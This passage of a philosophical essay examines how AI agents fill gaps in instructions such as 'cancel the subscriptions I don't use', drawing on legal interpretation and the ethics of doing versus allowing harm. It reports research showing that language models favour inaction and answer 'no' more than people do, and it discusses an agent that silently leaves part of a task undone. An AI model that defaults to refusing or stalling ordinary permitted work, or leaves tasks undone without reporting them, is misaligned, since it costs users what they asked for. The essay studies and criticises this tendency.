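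Fuller, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a military truck, in perfect working order, that some local people want to set up in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains why this is a deeper challenge than another doubtful case like the roller skates. A working truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. He was therefore challenging the idea that language alone fixes the core.

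Hart's critics also imagined a judge who works mechanically from features of past cases, such as having four wheels, travelling on land and carrying a person. This judge would admit helicopters to the park and keep out wheelchairs. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), Hart replied that such critics exaggerate, because doubt at the edges of a rule does not make the whole rule doubtful. This seems right. An agent that cancelled a service the user had opened that morning would have misread her under any theory of interpretation.

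In the subscriptions example, the gym membership resembles Fuller's truck. She has not gone since her injury, so in ordinary speech it is true that she doesn't use the gym. Whether the agent should cancel the membership depends on her purpose. If she wants to spend less this month, it should cancel, but if she wants to stop paying for things she no longer cares about, it should keep a membership she could never get back at the same price. The backup is more like Hart's bicycle, because competent speakers could disagree about whether she "uses" it.

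Hart's core is therefore of limited use to someone who wants literal reading as a fallback rule, because the words settle the matter there and leave no gap to fill. Hart accepted that a judge must look to something else in the penumbra, where the words no longer settle it. Literal reading does fill the gap when the instruction omits something. She did not mention saving the photos, so the agent does not save them. But when her words are ambiguous or vague, literal reading cannot fill the gap until somebody supplies a definition.

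### Two readings of "use"

Suppose the developer supplies one, under which a subscription counts as used if the user has logged in within the last 90 days. If her injury is older than that, the agent cancels all five subscriptions, and she saves €102 a month at this month's prices. Suppose instead that a subscription counts as used if anyone benefits from it. The backup protects her photos, the donation helps the people the charity serves, and her brother listens to the music, so the agent cancels only the film and gym subscriptions, and she saves €55 a month.

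People use the word "use" in both senses. "I never use that app" means that I never open it, while someone who says the village hall gets a lot of use is thinking of everyone who benefits from it. The word "I" in the instruction counts somewhat against the benefit definition, although an account holder could naturally say that she uses the family plan to give her brother music. The log-in definition doesn't come straight from her words either, since she never mentioned 90 days, and the films would stay if the limit were 180.

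The saver from the previous section will prefer the log-in definition for everything except the photos, and the giver will prefer the benefit definition. A developer who chose either definition without thinking about thrift or generosity would still be favoring one of these users over the other.

An agent could try to avoid choosing by finding out what most speakers mean by the word. Judges have begun to ask chatbots such questions. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how the American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping", and reports supporters' argument that a language model approximates a "majoritarian" reading of a text. Settling "use" this way would fill the gap with the majority's habits of speech, a majoritarian default that adds something the user did not say. If most people would not describe a donation as something they use, the giver would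 lose her donation because of how other people talk.

### Whether interpretation requires any one method

Sunstein (2015), in *There Is Nothing That Interpretation Just Is*, argues that no established method of interpretation follows from the meaning of the word, so a textualist cannot defend following the words by saying that this is simply what interpreting means. He accepts that someone who disregards the text is not interpreting it. Within that limit, a judge can be faithful to a constitution by asking what its authors intended, what the public of the time understood, or which understanding would make the system work best. Anyone who prefers one of these methods has to defend it on normative grounds, by arguing that it makes things better.

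Sunstein agrees that in conversation people usually look for the speaker's intention. If a friend asks you to meet her at "my favorite restaurant", you ask which one she has in mind, not which one critics prefer. He thinks the reason is practical, since you want to end up in the same restaurant. Similarly, an employee asks what a supervisor meant because following instructions rarely works otherwise. Both examples are closer than any statute to a user instructing her agent, and Sunstein doesn't think the words alone would be enough in either.

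He also points out that textualists themselves argue from consequences. Scalia recommends his method because it limits judges' discretion. The legal scholar Randy Barnett defends holding officials to a constitution's original meaning, provided the text is "sufficiently good". That condition matters for agents because drafters and committees may revise a bill for months, whereas the user typed her six words in a few seconds. An argument for holding a legislature to its text is much weaker when applied to her.

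In *Objects of Interpretation*, Ekins thinks Sunstein has misidentified what people interpret. He says they interpret another person's act of using words to convey something, and that understanding this act means working out what she meant to convey. Sunstein gave science-fiction characters who take everything literally as an example of a method that works badly. Ekins replies that the jokes about them are funny because the characters misunderstand people. Whether to obey an instruction is a separate question, which an employee can consider only once he has understood it.

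If Ekins is right, we can reject literal reading without weighing its consequences, because a literal agent has not understood its user. But his account, like Hart's core of settled meaning, doesn't resolve unclear cases. He holds that when an author's meaning is vague, making it precise is no longer interpretation, because there is no further meaning to find. A user who never considered whether a backup counts as something she uses conveyed nothing about it, so even an agent that understood her perfectly would need a rule for that case.

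Urbina (2024) departs from Sunstein in the opposite direction, arguing that it does not matter what interpretation is. He imagines a judge choosing among three methods, which promote justice, legal certainty and democracy respectively. If a theorist proved that the democratic method is not truly interpretation, it would still promote democracy just as well, so the judge would have the same reason to choose it. For Urbina, choosing a method is choosing how to act, and only reasons about how one should act can justify it. Facts about language or institutions count only when they bear on those reasons.

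He concludes that the best method can change with the circumstances and that nobody should commit to a single one. This is attractive for agents because a strict reading suits a bank transfer better than it suits planning a dinner. "Send €500 to Anna" has few gaps to fill, and an agent that interprets it inventively could do a lot of damage. But a developer who varies the method by task has to justify each choice, and so makes more normative judgements.

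*Non-Textualism and the Duck Season-Rabbit Season Dramaturgical Dyad*, a reply to Sunstein, objects that critics accuse textualism of relying on unstated norms when their own methods must do so too. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only textualism needs a normative defence, although Sunstein says every method needs one. But if every method relies on such norms, literal reading does too, so it does not spare the developer a normative choice.

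### Predictability as a neutral reason

Literal reading can be neutral in its justification even though it needs a normative defence. Bhatia, who has studied Scalia's approach to statutes, finds two values behind it: equal protection of the laws, and predictability and certainty. Neither requires ranking one conception of the good above another, so a developer who chose literal reading for its predictability to users would have a neutral justification, as the developer of the log rule did.

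Predictability matters more to a user who likes to plan and check her wording than to one who bought an agent so that she could stop thinking about details. This point is similar to Nagel's objection to Rawls's primary goods, and it counts against any claim that literal reading is neutral before all other values. It does not show that the developer thinks less of the second user's way of life.

Literal reading is less even-handed in its effects. The American judge Richard Posner, reviewing Scalia and Garner's book, argued that textualism is not politically neutral, even if the text is. It requires legislators to foresee every situation and provide for it in words, so statutes achieve less, which suits people who want less government. A literal agent likewise best serves users who can foresee exceptions and have time to write them down. A lawyer might have protected her photos by typing "except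 anything that stores my files".

Predictability also isn't enough to decide between readings. Both definitions of "use" are predictable to someone who knows them. If anything, predictability tends to favour the log-in definition, which ignores gifts, because an agent can check a log-in record more easily than it can tell who benefits from a charity. A user who doesn't know the definition will predict the result from her own idea of what she asked for, and would probably be astonished to lose the photos.

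Grill's discussion of Sher showed that a neutral argument is easy to produce if nobody checks whether it is any good. The argument from predictability holds only if different readers, given only the words, reach the same result. Researchers can test this on AI models.

### How far models agree about a rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models disagree about what a written rule requires. The researchers reworded 56 principles from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) then judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied.

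On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. The figure exceeded 85 percent for two of these rules: one on the right to equality and fair treatment, and one requiring a response to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit". Because a single dissenting model counts as disagreement, these figures do not show that the panel usually split evenly. The rules are also unusually lofty. A rule about log-in records would presumably cause much less disagreement, but users also need help with many matters that are less straightforward.

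He and colleagues also tested how the models read rules by default. Each model judged the same cases three times, once with no guidance, once told to read the rule broadly, for its purpose, and once told to read it narrowly, for its text. Where the broad and narrow readings led to opposite verdicts, the unguided verdict usually matched the broad one. This held for all five models on average, with exceptions for particular rules, such as one against offending non-western cultures. A strategy based on the omitted-case canon, the legal maxim that a reader should add nothing to a text, was among those that matched the unguided verdicts least. Developers who want models like these to read literally will have to train or instruct them to do so.

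The experiment then borrowed two remedies from law. Canons of construction are maxims that tell judges how to read statutes. He and colleagues turned ten of them into prompts, added the broad and narrow instructions, and tested these 12 strategies on 5,000 conversations with the five rules that had divided the panel most. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

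where p is the share of judges who answer yes. Five judges who agree have an entropy of 0. If they split four to one it is 0.72, and if they split three to two it is 0.97. For each of the five rules, entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy to follow. Giving all of them the same strategy usually brought them closer together, but how much it helped depended on the rule. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, and only a few with the one about humanity's benefit.

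Legal scholars once scorned canons. Doerfler (2022), in *Late-Stage Textualism*, recalls Karl Llewellyn's charge that canons contradict one another, so a judge can pick whichever leads to the result he wants and present his choice as law. In the experiment, the researchers picked the canon and gave it to every model, so the results do not refute Llewellyn. They show that models agree more once someone has decided how the models should read, a decision the developer would make for agents.

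The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each of the 12 strategies, as if it were 12 interpreters. He and colleagues kept wordings that reduced the disagreement and that most of their seven human annotators did not consider a substantial change of meaning. They tried this on five rules and measured the results on the 5,000 held-out conversations.

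| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Rewritten duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Discourage and oppose them | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | Respect them | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, speech and religion | Respect the right | Contain nothing that violates the right | 0.317 | 0.051 |
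| Threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The highest starting value, 0.413, is about what would result if one of the 12 interpreters disagreed with the rest in every conversation. After rewriting, the interpreters nearly always agreed, though they were all the same model given different instructions.

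Three of the five rewritten rules became clearer by requiring less. One original rule told a model to discourage torture, while the new version only tells it not to promote torture. A pasta recipe arguably breaks the original rule, because it does nothing to discourage torture, but it clearly complies with the new one. Consistent judgements are not necessarily the ones the rule's author wanted, as He and colleagues warn. Here, the rule became more predictable partly because it no longer requires the model to act, which is a loss for anyone who thinks that duty is important.

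### Models that read more literally than people do

The same model can read the same rule differently depending on how long it reasons. Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users or developers can often adjust how much. Kou and colleagues used this setting to study words such as "some" and "or". They told a model that a speaker had said "Some boys play", asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believed not all of them did, and varied only the amount of reasoning.

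More thinking made most models more literal. In 30 of 40 open models, it reduced at least one of two everyday readings, taking "some" to mean "not all" and taking "or" to mean "not both". In Qwen3-32B, the rate of everyday readings fell by 51.3 percentage points for "some" and 46.5 for "or". In OpenAI's GPT-5, the rates were 20.6 and 18.8 points lower at high effort than at minimal effort. Four of the open models became less literal, and in DeepSeek-V4 thinking made the everyday reading of "some" more common.

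Kou and colleagues cut models' reasoning off at different points and demanded an answer. The models tended to accept the everyday reading early and reject it later. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 37 points more often with 128 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) than with none, and 22 points less often with 1,024 tokens than with none. But thinking made the same model better at inferences that depend on the situation. It improved by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 17.5 points on one test of working out what an indirect answer meant. Thinking therefore weakens the implications that come with a logical word and strengthens those that a reader has to work out from the context.

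Models can also respond differently to instructions with the same literal meaning. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) asked six models to use a given keyword exactly once. They complied 77.4 percent of the time when the instruction stated this positively, 55.3 percent when it prohibited any other number, and 44.3 percent when it told them to avoid any other number. In a group of seven models, the share of answers that left the keyword out rose from 22.8 percent with the positive wording to 58.9 percent with the "avoid" wording. Some models, including Claude Haiku, hardly changed. For the others, a user could not have predicted the result from the literal meaning of the instruction alone.

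Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and pay too little attention to the words. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found that they often gave a familiar interpretation of a passage and overlooked a changed tense or an altered quotation. In one item, one speaker announces a long backstory and the other replies, "Drop the lore man", which can mean "tell me" or "spare me". Gemini mentioned both meanings and then dismissed one.

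These experiments tested what models say about sentences and how they write, so agents with access to someone's accounts may behave differently. If the pattern Kou and colleagues found does carry over, it could cost users money. Suppose the user had turned up the agent's thinking to make it more careful, then written, "Cancel the films or the gym." Most people would cancel one and perhaps ask which. In logic, "or" permits both, and an agent that read it that way could cancel both, saving her €55 a month but losing her a gym price she can't get back.

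## Doing as little as possible, and the difference between acts and omissions

An agent told to "cancel the films or the gym" could also cancel just one, reasoning that one is enough. It would then be following minimal action, the fallback rule of doing the least that the instruction allows. The rule appeals to users whose agents have done more than they asked. It also looks modest, because an agent that does nothing about a matter the user left open seems not to interfere with her values.

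### Least of what

The rule of minimal action is incomplete until somebody decides what the agent should minimize. Let A be the set of actions that fit some reading of the instruction, and let m be a measure that assigns each action a number. The rule picks the action in A with the lowest m. The user's words give the agent a rough idea of A but don't specify m.

Suppose, generously, that all 32 combinations of keeping and cancelling fit some reading of "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use". If the agent minimises the number of steps it takes, it cancels nothing, and the user pays €106 next month. If it minimises her spending, it cancels all five subscriptions, and she pays nothing. If it minimises the number of other people who lose something (leaving out the companies), eight combinations tie, because it has to keep the donation and her brother's music but can keep or cancel the films,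 the backup and the gym. The saver would want the agent to minimise spending, and the giver would want it to minimise other people's losses.

A developer might require the agent to cancel at least one subscription, on the grounds that cancelling none would not be obeying at all. An agent that minimizes the number of steps would then cancel whichever subscription has the shortest cancellation form.

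An agent can also take few steps and still be careless. If it has decided to cancel the backup, it could save the photos by first opening the backup to see what it holds and then downloading them. Those are extra steps, so an agent that kept its steps to a minimum would skip them and lose the photos.

Still, counting steps seems the natural choice. If the agent cancels the gym membership, it seems to have caused the loss of the old price, whereas a payment that continues seems like something that was happening anyway. This intuition has a long history in moral philosophy.

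### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example from Frances Kamm, in which a driver is taking five people to hospital for life-saving antivenom. A healthy person is blocking the only road. It seems wrong to run him over, even though the five will die if the driver stops.

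Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to the sequence or failing to stop it. Foot thought this difference mattered because people's rights against interference are generally stronger than their rights to be helped.

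Warren Quinn asked instead whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act. He also tried to explain why rights against interference should be stronger than rights to be helped. If others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he argued, the man would have no real say over his body, and it would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this shows only that some rights must come first, and that Quinn's argument doesn't rule out that they are rights over the upper half of the body.

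Fiona Woollard tried to supply what was missing from Quinn's argument. She thinks our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if we are protected from two kinds of imposition. A rule against doing harm protects us from other people damaging what is ours, and a permission to allow harm protects us from having to use it however others need.

These philosophers disagree about where to draw the line, but none of them does it by counting the steps a person takes. Foot pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. Jonathan Bennett described the reverse case, in which a benefactor phones her attorney to cancel a direct debit, and by withdrawing her help lets a starving child die.

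The charity gift in the subscriptions example is almost the same case. The agent has to act to cancel it, but the effect is that the user stops helping. A defender of the distinction could therefore class the cancellation as allowing harm, although an agent that counted steps would treat cancelling as the more serious choice.

The backup is harder to classify. Jeff McMahan holds that someone who withdraws a protection merely allows the resulting harm if she provided the protection herself and it either needs her continued support or has not yet begun to work. The user pays for the backup every month, so by cancelling it she would only allow her photos to disappear. McMahan accepts that one person can act on another's behalf. On his test, whether the agent destroys the photos or merely allows them to disappear may depend on whether it counts as acting for the user when she never considered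 the matter.

### The case against the distinction

James Rachels asked readers to compare two men. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own cousin, finds him already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Quinn replied that two people can be equally blameworthy even if one kind of conduct is usually harder to justify. The police need less justification to enter a home than ordinary citizens do, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a burglary. Shelly Kagan, who rejects the distinction, also warned against drawing a general conclusion from one pair of cases, because a factor that makes no difference in the bathroom case could still matter elsewhere.

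Kagan's own objection was that nobody could define the distinction between doing and allowing harm in a way that fitted people's intuitions. One proposal was that a person merely allows a harm if it would have happened even if he had never existed. Kagan imagined a king who refuses to feed his spendthrift younger brother, who then starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and would not have starved, yet the king plainly only lets him die. Asking what would have happened if the person had reacted differently erases the distinction, because a bystander who watches a woman drown could also have reacted differently.

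Bennett defined the distinction in a way that undermined its importance. Roughly, a person does a harm if most of the ways he could have behaved at the time would have avoided it, and allows it if most would not. Someone who pours salt on a slug does the harm, since the slug would have lived if he had done almost anything else. Someone who fails to lift a slug out of the path of a car allows the harm, since nearly everything he could have done would have left it there. Most readers concluded that the number of alternatives could have no moral importance in itself. Bennett suggested that killing seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid.

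Critics attacked Bennett's definition with cases about keeping still. In one, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would prevent the explosion, so Bennett's definition implies that Henry does the harm by sitting still, whereas most people would say that he allows it. Woollard later tried to give an account that fits such intuitions and explains why they matter.

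Subscriptions make it hard to believe that it always matters whether an outcome requires action. A company can design a film subscription to renew each month unless the customer cancels, or to lapse unless she renews it. An agent that takes as few steps as possible will keep the first subscription and lose the second, even if the user wants the same for both.

### What the safe choice assumes

People often treat leaving things undone as the safe choice for an uncertain agent. Written out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

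1. The agent may make the user worse off either by cancelling something she wanted or by leaving something she did not want.
2. If it cancels, it does the harm. If it leaves the payment running, it only allows the harm.
3. Doing a harm is worse than allowing an equal one.
4. So when the likely losses are equal, the agent should leave the payment running.

Suppose there is an even chance that the user will return to the gym. If the agent keeps the membership and she never goes back, she loses €240, paying €40 a month for the six months she takes to notice. If it cancels and she does go back, she also loses €240, paying €10 a month more than before for two years. With the losses equal, only the third premise gives the agent a reason to keep the membership. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, reject that premise and would accept either choice. If she would take seven months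 to notice, keeping the membership would risk €280, so consequentialists would want the agent to cancel. A defender of the third premise could still tell it to do nothing.

The second premise is doubtful too, since cancelling the donation is arguably a way of allowing harm. A developer could drop both premises and argue that leaving things undone usually has better results than acting. Consequentialists could accept that claim because it is about results, but the developer would have to check it task by task. It holds for the backup but probably not for the films.

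Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill object that the distinction between acts and omissions, taken seriously, leads to paralysis. Almost anything we do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is especially hard to justify, we should be as passive as possible. Charlotte Unruh answers that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour, judged in advance, raises somebody's risk of harm. Her reply also means that an agent need not be timid in general, because it gives no reason to avoid cancelling the payment when that puts nobody at greater risk than leaving it in place.

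### Whether a government can omit anything

The argument that some default is unavoidable closely resembles one in criminal law. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) assumed that a study was correct in finding that each execution prevented about eighteen murders on average, and asked what would follow. Critics consider such findings highly suspect, but the argument does not depend on this example.

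A government can adopt Package A, which contains prison terms and programmes to prevent reoffending, or Package B, which adds the death penalty. If the study is right, Package A leads to more deaths. Its supporters might say that the state kills when it executes someone, but merely fails to prevent murders when it doesn't use the death penalty. Sunstein and Vermeule reply that a government with Package A has also chosen a policy, even if it only leaves old laws in force. They imagine an absolute monarch who defines homicide and sets the sentences for it, then claims that she is as free as a private person not to intervene when her subjects kill one another. They find this claim farcical because the rules she has set help determine how many people die.

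One response was that an execution is still a different kind of wrong from a murder the state failed to deter, because the state kills on purpose and, if the punishment is unjustified, also commits an injustice against the person it punishes. *Killing in Good Conscience* adds that the same logic would justify any injustice by a state that promised to prevent more. These replies are strong against the conclusion about executions, but they don't refute the point that the government is making a choice. It can't defend Package A by saying that it chose nothing, so it has to defend the package on its merits, which it can do by arguing that executions wrong people in a special way.

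A developer is in much the same position as the monarch, because it decides whether its agent will cancel or leave things alone when in doubt. Even when the agent does nothing in a particular case, the developer has chosen the rule it follows.

The argument applies less clearly to the agent, which sets no rules for anybody. Sunstein and Vermeule mention three grounds on which an individual might defend the distinction: people who do harm show a worse character than people who fail to prevent it, a duty to prevent harm would take away much of a person's freedom to live her own life, and a legal system that tried to assess everybody's omissions would be overwhelmed.

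Freedom is the weakest ground for applying the distinction to an agent, because an agent has no private life for its task to interrupt. Woollard likewise argues that the permission to allow harm exists to protect people's control over their own bodies and belongings. Kamm has noted that reasons drawn from a person's own point of view may not apply to machines without subjective experience, whereas reasons drawn from the victim's status apply whoever or whatever does the harm. If so, an agent should be bound by the rule against doing harm but should not have the matching permission to allow it. The practical worry about endless omissions remains, because nobody could list everything an agent might usefully have done. But it has much less force once the agent has a task, because only omissions that bear on the task need to be considered.

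### Someone who has accepted the job

English law generally does not require people to rescue strangers, but it can hold them liable for failing to do something they have taken on a duty to do. In 1902, a court convicted a railway gatekeeper of manslaughter after he left a level-crossing gate open and a train killed the driver of a horse and cart. His contract required him to close the gate. A passer-by who noticed the open gate and walked on would probably have committed no crime.

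Suppose the user gives her instruction to a human assistant. He cancels the films but is unsure about the gym, so he leaves it and doesn't mention it. She assumes that he has dealt with everything and stops checking her statements. Six months later, she has paid €240 for a gym she wanted to leave. If he had turned the job down, she would have cancelled the membership herself that evening. By doing nothing about the gym, he has made her worse off than she would have been without an assistant, which makes him more like Foot's missing actor than a passer-by.

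Most of the harm came from his not telling her. If he had written, "I left the gym because you'd lose your old price", she could have settled the matter in a minute. But writing to her is another step, and an agent that strictly minimised its steps would not take it. A more sensible rule would have the agent do little and report what it left undone, but the duty to report doesn't follow from doing as little as possible and would have to be added.

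But accepting a task does not settle every gap. The assistant plainly took on the films, but it is much less clear that he took on the charity gift, since a person could deny that a donation is a subscription. If he never accepted that part of the job, he did not fail in a duty by leaving it alone. Whether he accepted it depends on what the instruction covered, which the gap leaves open. The duty therefore counts against silently doing nothing about the whole instruction, but it does not settle whether the agent should cancel the donation. Woollard herself argues that applying the distinction to those who design and use machines will depend partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish.

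### Reasons for doing less that do not need the doctrine

A developer could prefer agents that do less without believing that doing harm is worse than allowing it. One reason is that responsibility is easier to trace for actions than for omissions. If an agent cancels a user's gym membership, there is a record of the time and account, so she can find out what happened and complain to somebody. There is no comparable record of everything an agent did not do. Camilla Colombo has suggested that the difference between doing and allowing is a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm. She thinks it works well in standard cases but less well in unusual or underdescribed ones. Instructions with gaps are often underdescribed cases, so the rule may be less reliable for them.

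Doing less can also keep the user in charge. If the agent leaves the donation running, she can still decide to cancel it tomorrow. This works only if she knows there is a decision to make and can still make it. An agent that leaves her passport application unsent also leaves the decision to her, but she may not find out until it is too late to get a passport for her trip.

The argument from errors is the easiest to put into numbers. If an agent has a 2 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in n steps is

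1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each cancellation takes four steps, an agent that cancels one subscription has about an 8 percent chance of getting something wrong, and an agent that cancels all five has about a 33 percent chance. That risk matters because a mistake in someone's bank account can be expensive. But the formula counts only mistakes in what the agent does, so an agent that does nothing has no chance of error, even if the user wanted all five payments stopped. The argument for doing less is strongest for steps that are likely to go wrong and achieve little, and it is no reason to skip an easy step that the task needs.

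Together, these considerations make a respectable case for restraint, and none of them ranks saving above giving. A developer who adopts minimal action because it makes responsibility easy to trace satisfies neutrality of justification, just as one who chose literal reading for its predictability would. Perhaps surprisingly, so does a developer who adopts minimal action because he believes doing harm is worse than allowing it. That belief ranks ways of bringing harm about, not ways of living, so a devout citizen and a mountaineer could both hold it or both reject it. But a consequentialist user would then have an agent that acts on a moral principle she thinks is false. The developer would have stayed out of the dispute about the good life but taken a side in a dispute about right and wrong. Justifying minimal action by responsibility, control and error avoids both disputes.

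Minimal action does worse on neutrality of effects. If the agent minimises steps and cancels nothing, the saver keeps paying the €96 a month she wanted to cut, which covers everything except the backup. The giver keeps paying €59 for the films and the gym. Compared with what each wanted from the instruction, the rule costs the saver more. It looks even-handed only if the baseline is that the payments continue, and choosing that baseline needs its own argument.

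### Omission bias in people

Omission bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. If people have no good reason to judge the two differently, the feeling that an idle agent is safe may be weak evidence that it is.

In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about vaccinating a child against a deadly disease when the vaccine could also kill. Many refused even when the vaccine was less likely to kill the child than the disease was. People were also more reluctant when the vaccine's risk was ambiguous. An agent with a gap in its instructions faces similar ambiguity, and a developer's staff may prefer inaction for the same reason.

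In a 1991 paper, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron compared how people judged acts and omissions that had the same intention. In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that a certain salad dressing will make him ill. The player either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent orders it. Many readers judged the recommendation to be worse. In *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (2020), Jamison, Yay and Feldman registered their plans in advance and successfully repeated an experiment from the 1991 paper with 313 participants.

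Whether this is a bias or sound moral judgement depends on who is right in the dispute between Foot and her critics. Someone who believes doing harm is worse than allowing it will find it reasonable to judge the tennis player more harshly for speaking. The vaccine refusals are harder to defend, because parents who refuse expose their own child to the greater risk.

In other experiments, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that people's moral appraisal of a behaviour affected whether they classified it as doing or allowing. If this is right, a developer cannot instruct an agent to avoid doing harm and expect the instruction to be free of moral judgement, since someone may classify cancelling the backup as "doing" because they already think it is wrong.

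### Omission bias in language models

Language models, which most current agents are built on, can show the same tendency more strongly. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Participants and models considered 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine problems that set a person's own interest against the common good.

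In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. In the other nine problems, they were more altruistic than people, but their answers again depended on whether altruism required action. One problem concerned someone who hates a job that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25 percent of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, and about half the time when it meant acting. People chose it about half the time either way.

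The models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Cheung and colleagues adapted dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and compared questions about doing something with questions about not doing it. The wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. An agent built on such a model might answer "no" to both "Should I cancel the gym membership?" and "Should I keep it?", so the result would depend on which question it happened to ask.

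Cheung and colleagues traced both tendencies to training. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only its initial training on text, one that its developer had trained further as a chatbot, and one called Centaur, which researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases towards inaction and "no". Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it matters for neutrality because it suggests a preference for inaction can be a by-product of what the developer rewarded.

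Later tests give more mixed results. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in pain on the road, and must decide whether to tell a friend to kill it. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver stops him. If a model's answers consistently favour killing the deer, it should answer "yes" to giving the order and "no" to stopping the friend. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen inaction in both versions, even though the deer is killed in only one of them. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, and they call answering "yes" both times action bias.

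| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Most of these models usually kept to one outcome. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash erred towards action more often than towards inaction, so omission bias is not a fixed feature of language models. In three families of open models, the larger version was less biased towards inaction than the smaller one. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and could behave differently.

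Two features of the test probably raise its figures for omission bias. First, Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which five simulated philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, consistently disagreed. Eight models favoured inaction in both versions about 30 percent of the time on these dilemmas, compared with 17 percent on a random sample of all the dilemmas. Second, the inactive answer is always "no", so a model with the general tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found would score as biased towards inaction even if it had no preference between acting and not acting.

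Even the layout of a question can affect results of this kind. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could change when the experimenter relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Models from different companies also differ in how closely they follow the kind of moral theory that supports the distinction. The Decoder reported results from Philosophy Bench, a test that includes requests to break deontological principles, which forbid some acts even when those acts would have better outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24 percent of such requests. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach the most when given standing instructions to do so. A user who switches her agent to a different model may therefore change the moral theory it uses to fill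 gaps in her instructions, without knowing that it was using one.

Lee and colleagues tried to reduce omission bias by changing the prompt. When they asked eight models to reason step by step, the average rate at which a model chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma fell from 30 to 14 percent, but the rate at which it chose action in both rose from 6 to 14 percent. Asking the models to argue against their first answer raised the inaction rate to 40 percent, and asking them to imagine the reversed situation raised it to 57 percent. Asking them to state a moral principle before answering lowered the average to 21 percent, but raised the smallest Llama model's rate from 49 to 90 percent.

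## Keeping things as they are

Under the status quo rule, an agent leaves unchanged whatever the user did not ask it to change. This often looks like minimal action, but minimal action limits what the agent does, while the status quo rule limits what happens to the user's affairs. Someone looking after a friend's house for the winter has to water the plants and run the heating to keep it as it was. If they did as little as possible, the plants would die and the pipes might freeze.

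In the subscriptions example, the user asked for a change, so the status quo rule applies only to the payments she may not have meant. Suppose the agent decides that she plainly doesn't use the films and is unsure about the other four. It cancels the films and leaves the rest, and she pays €87 a month. Then suppose her bank card expires, and the charity will drop her gift unless somebody enters the new number. An agent that took as few steps as possible would let the gift lapse, but one following the status quo rule would enter the number.

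### What counts as staying the same

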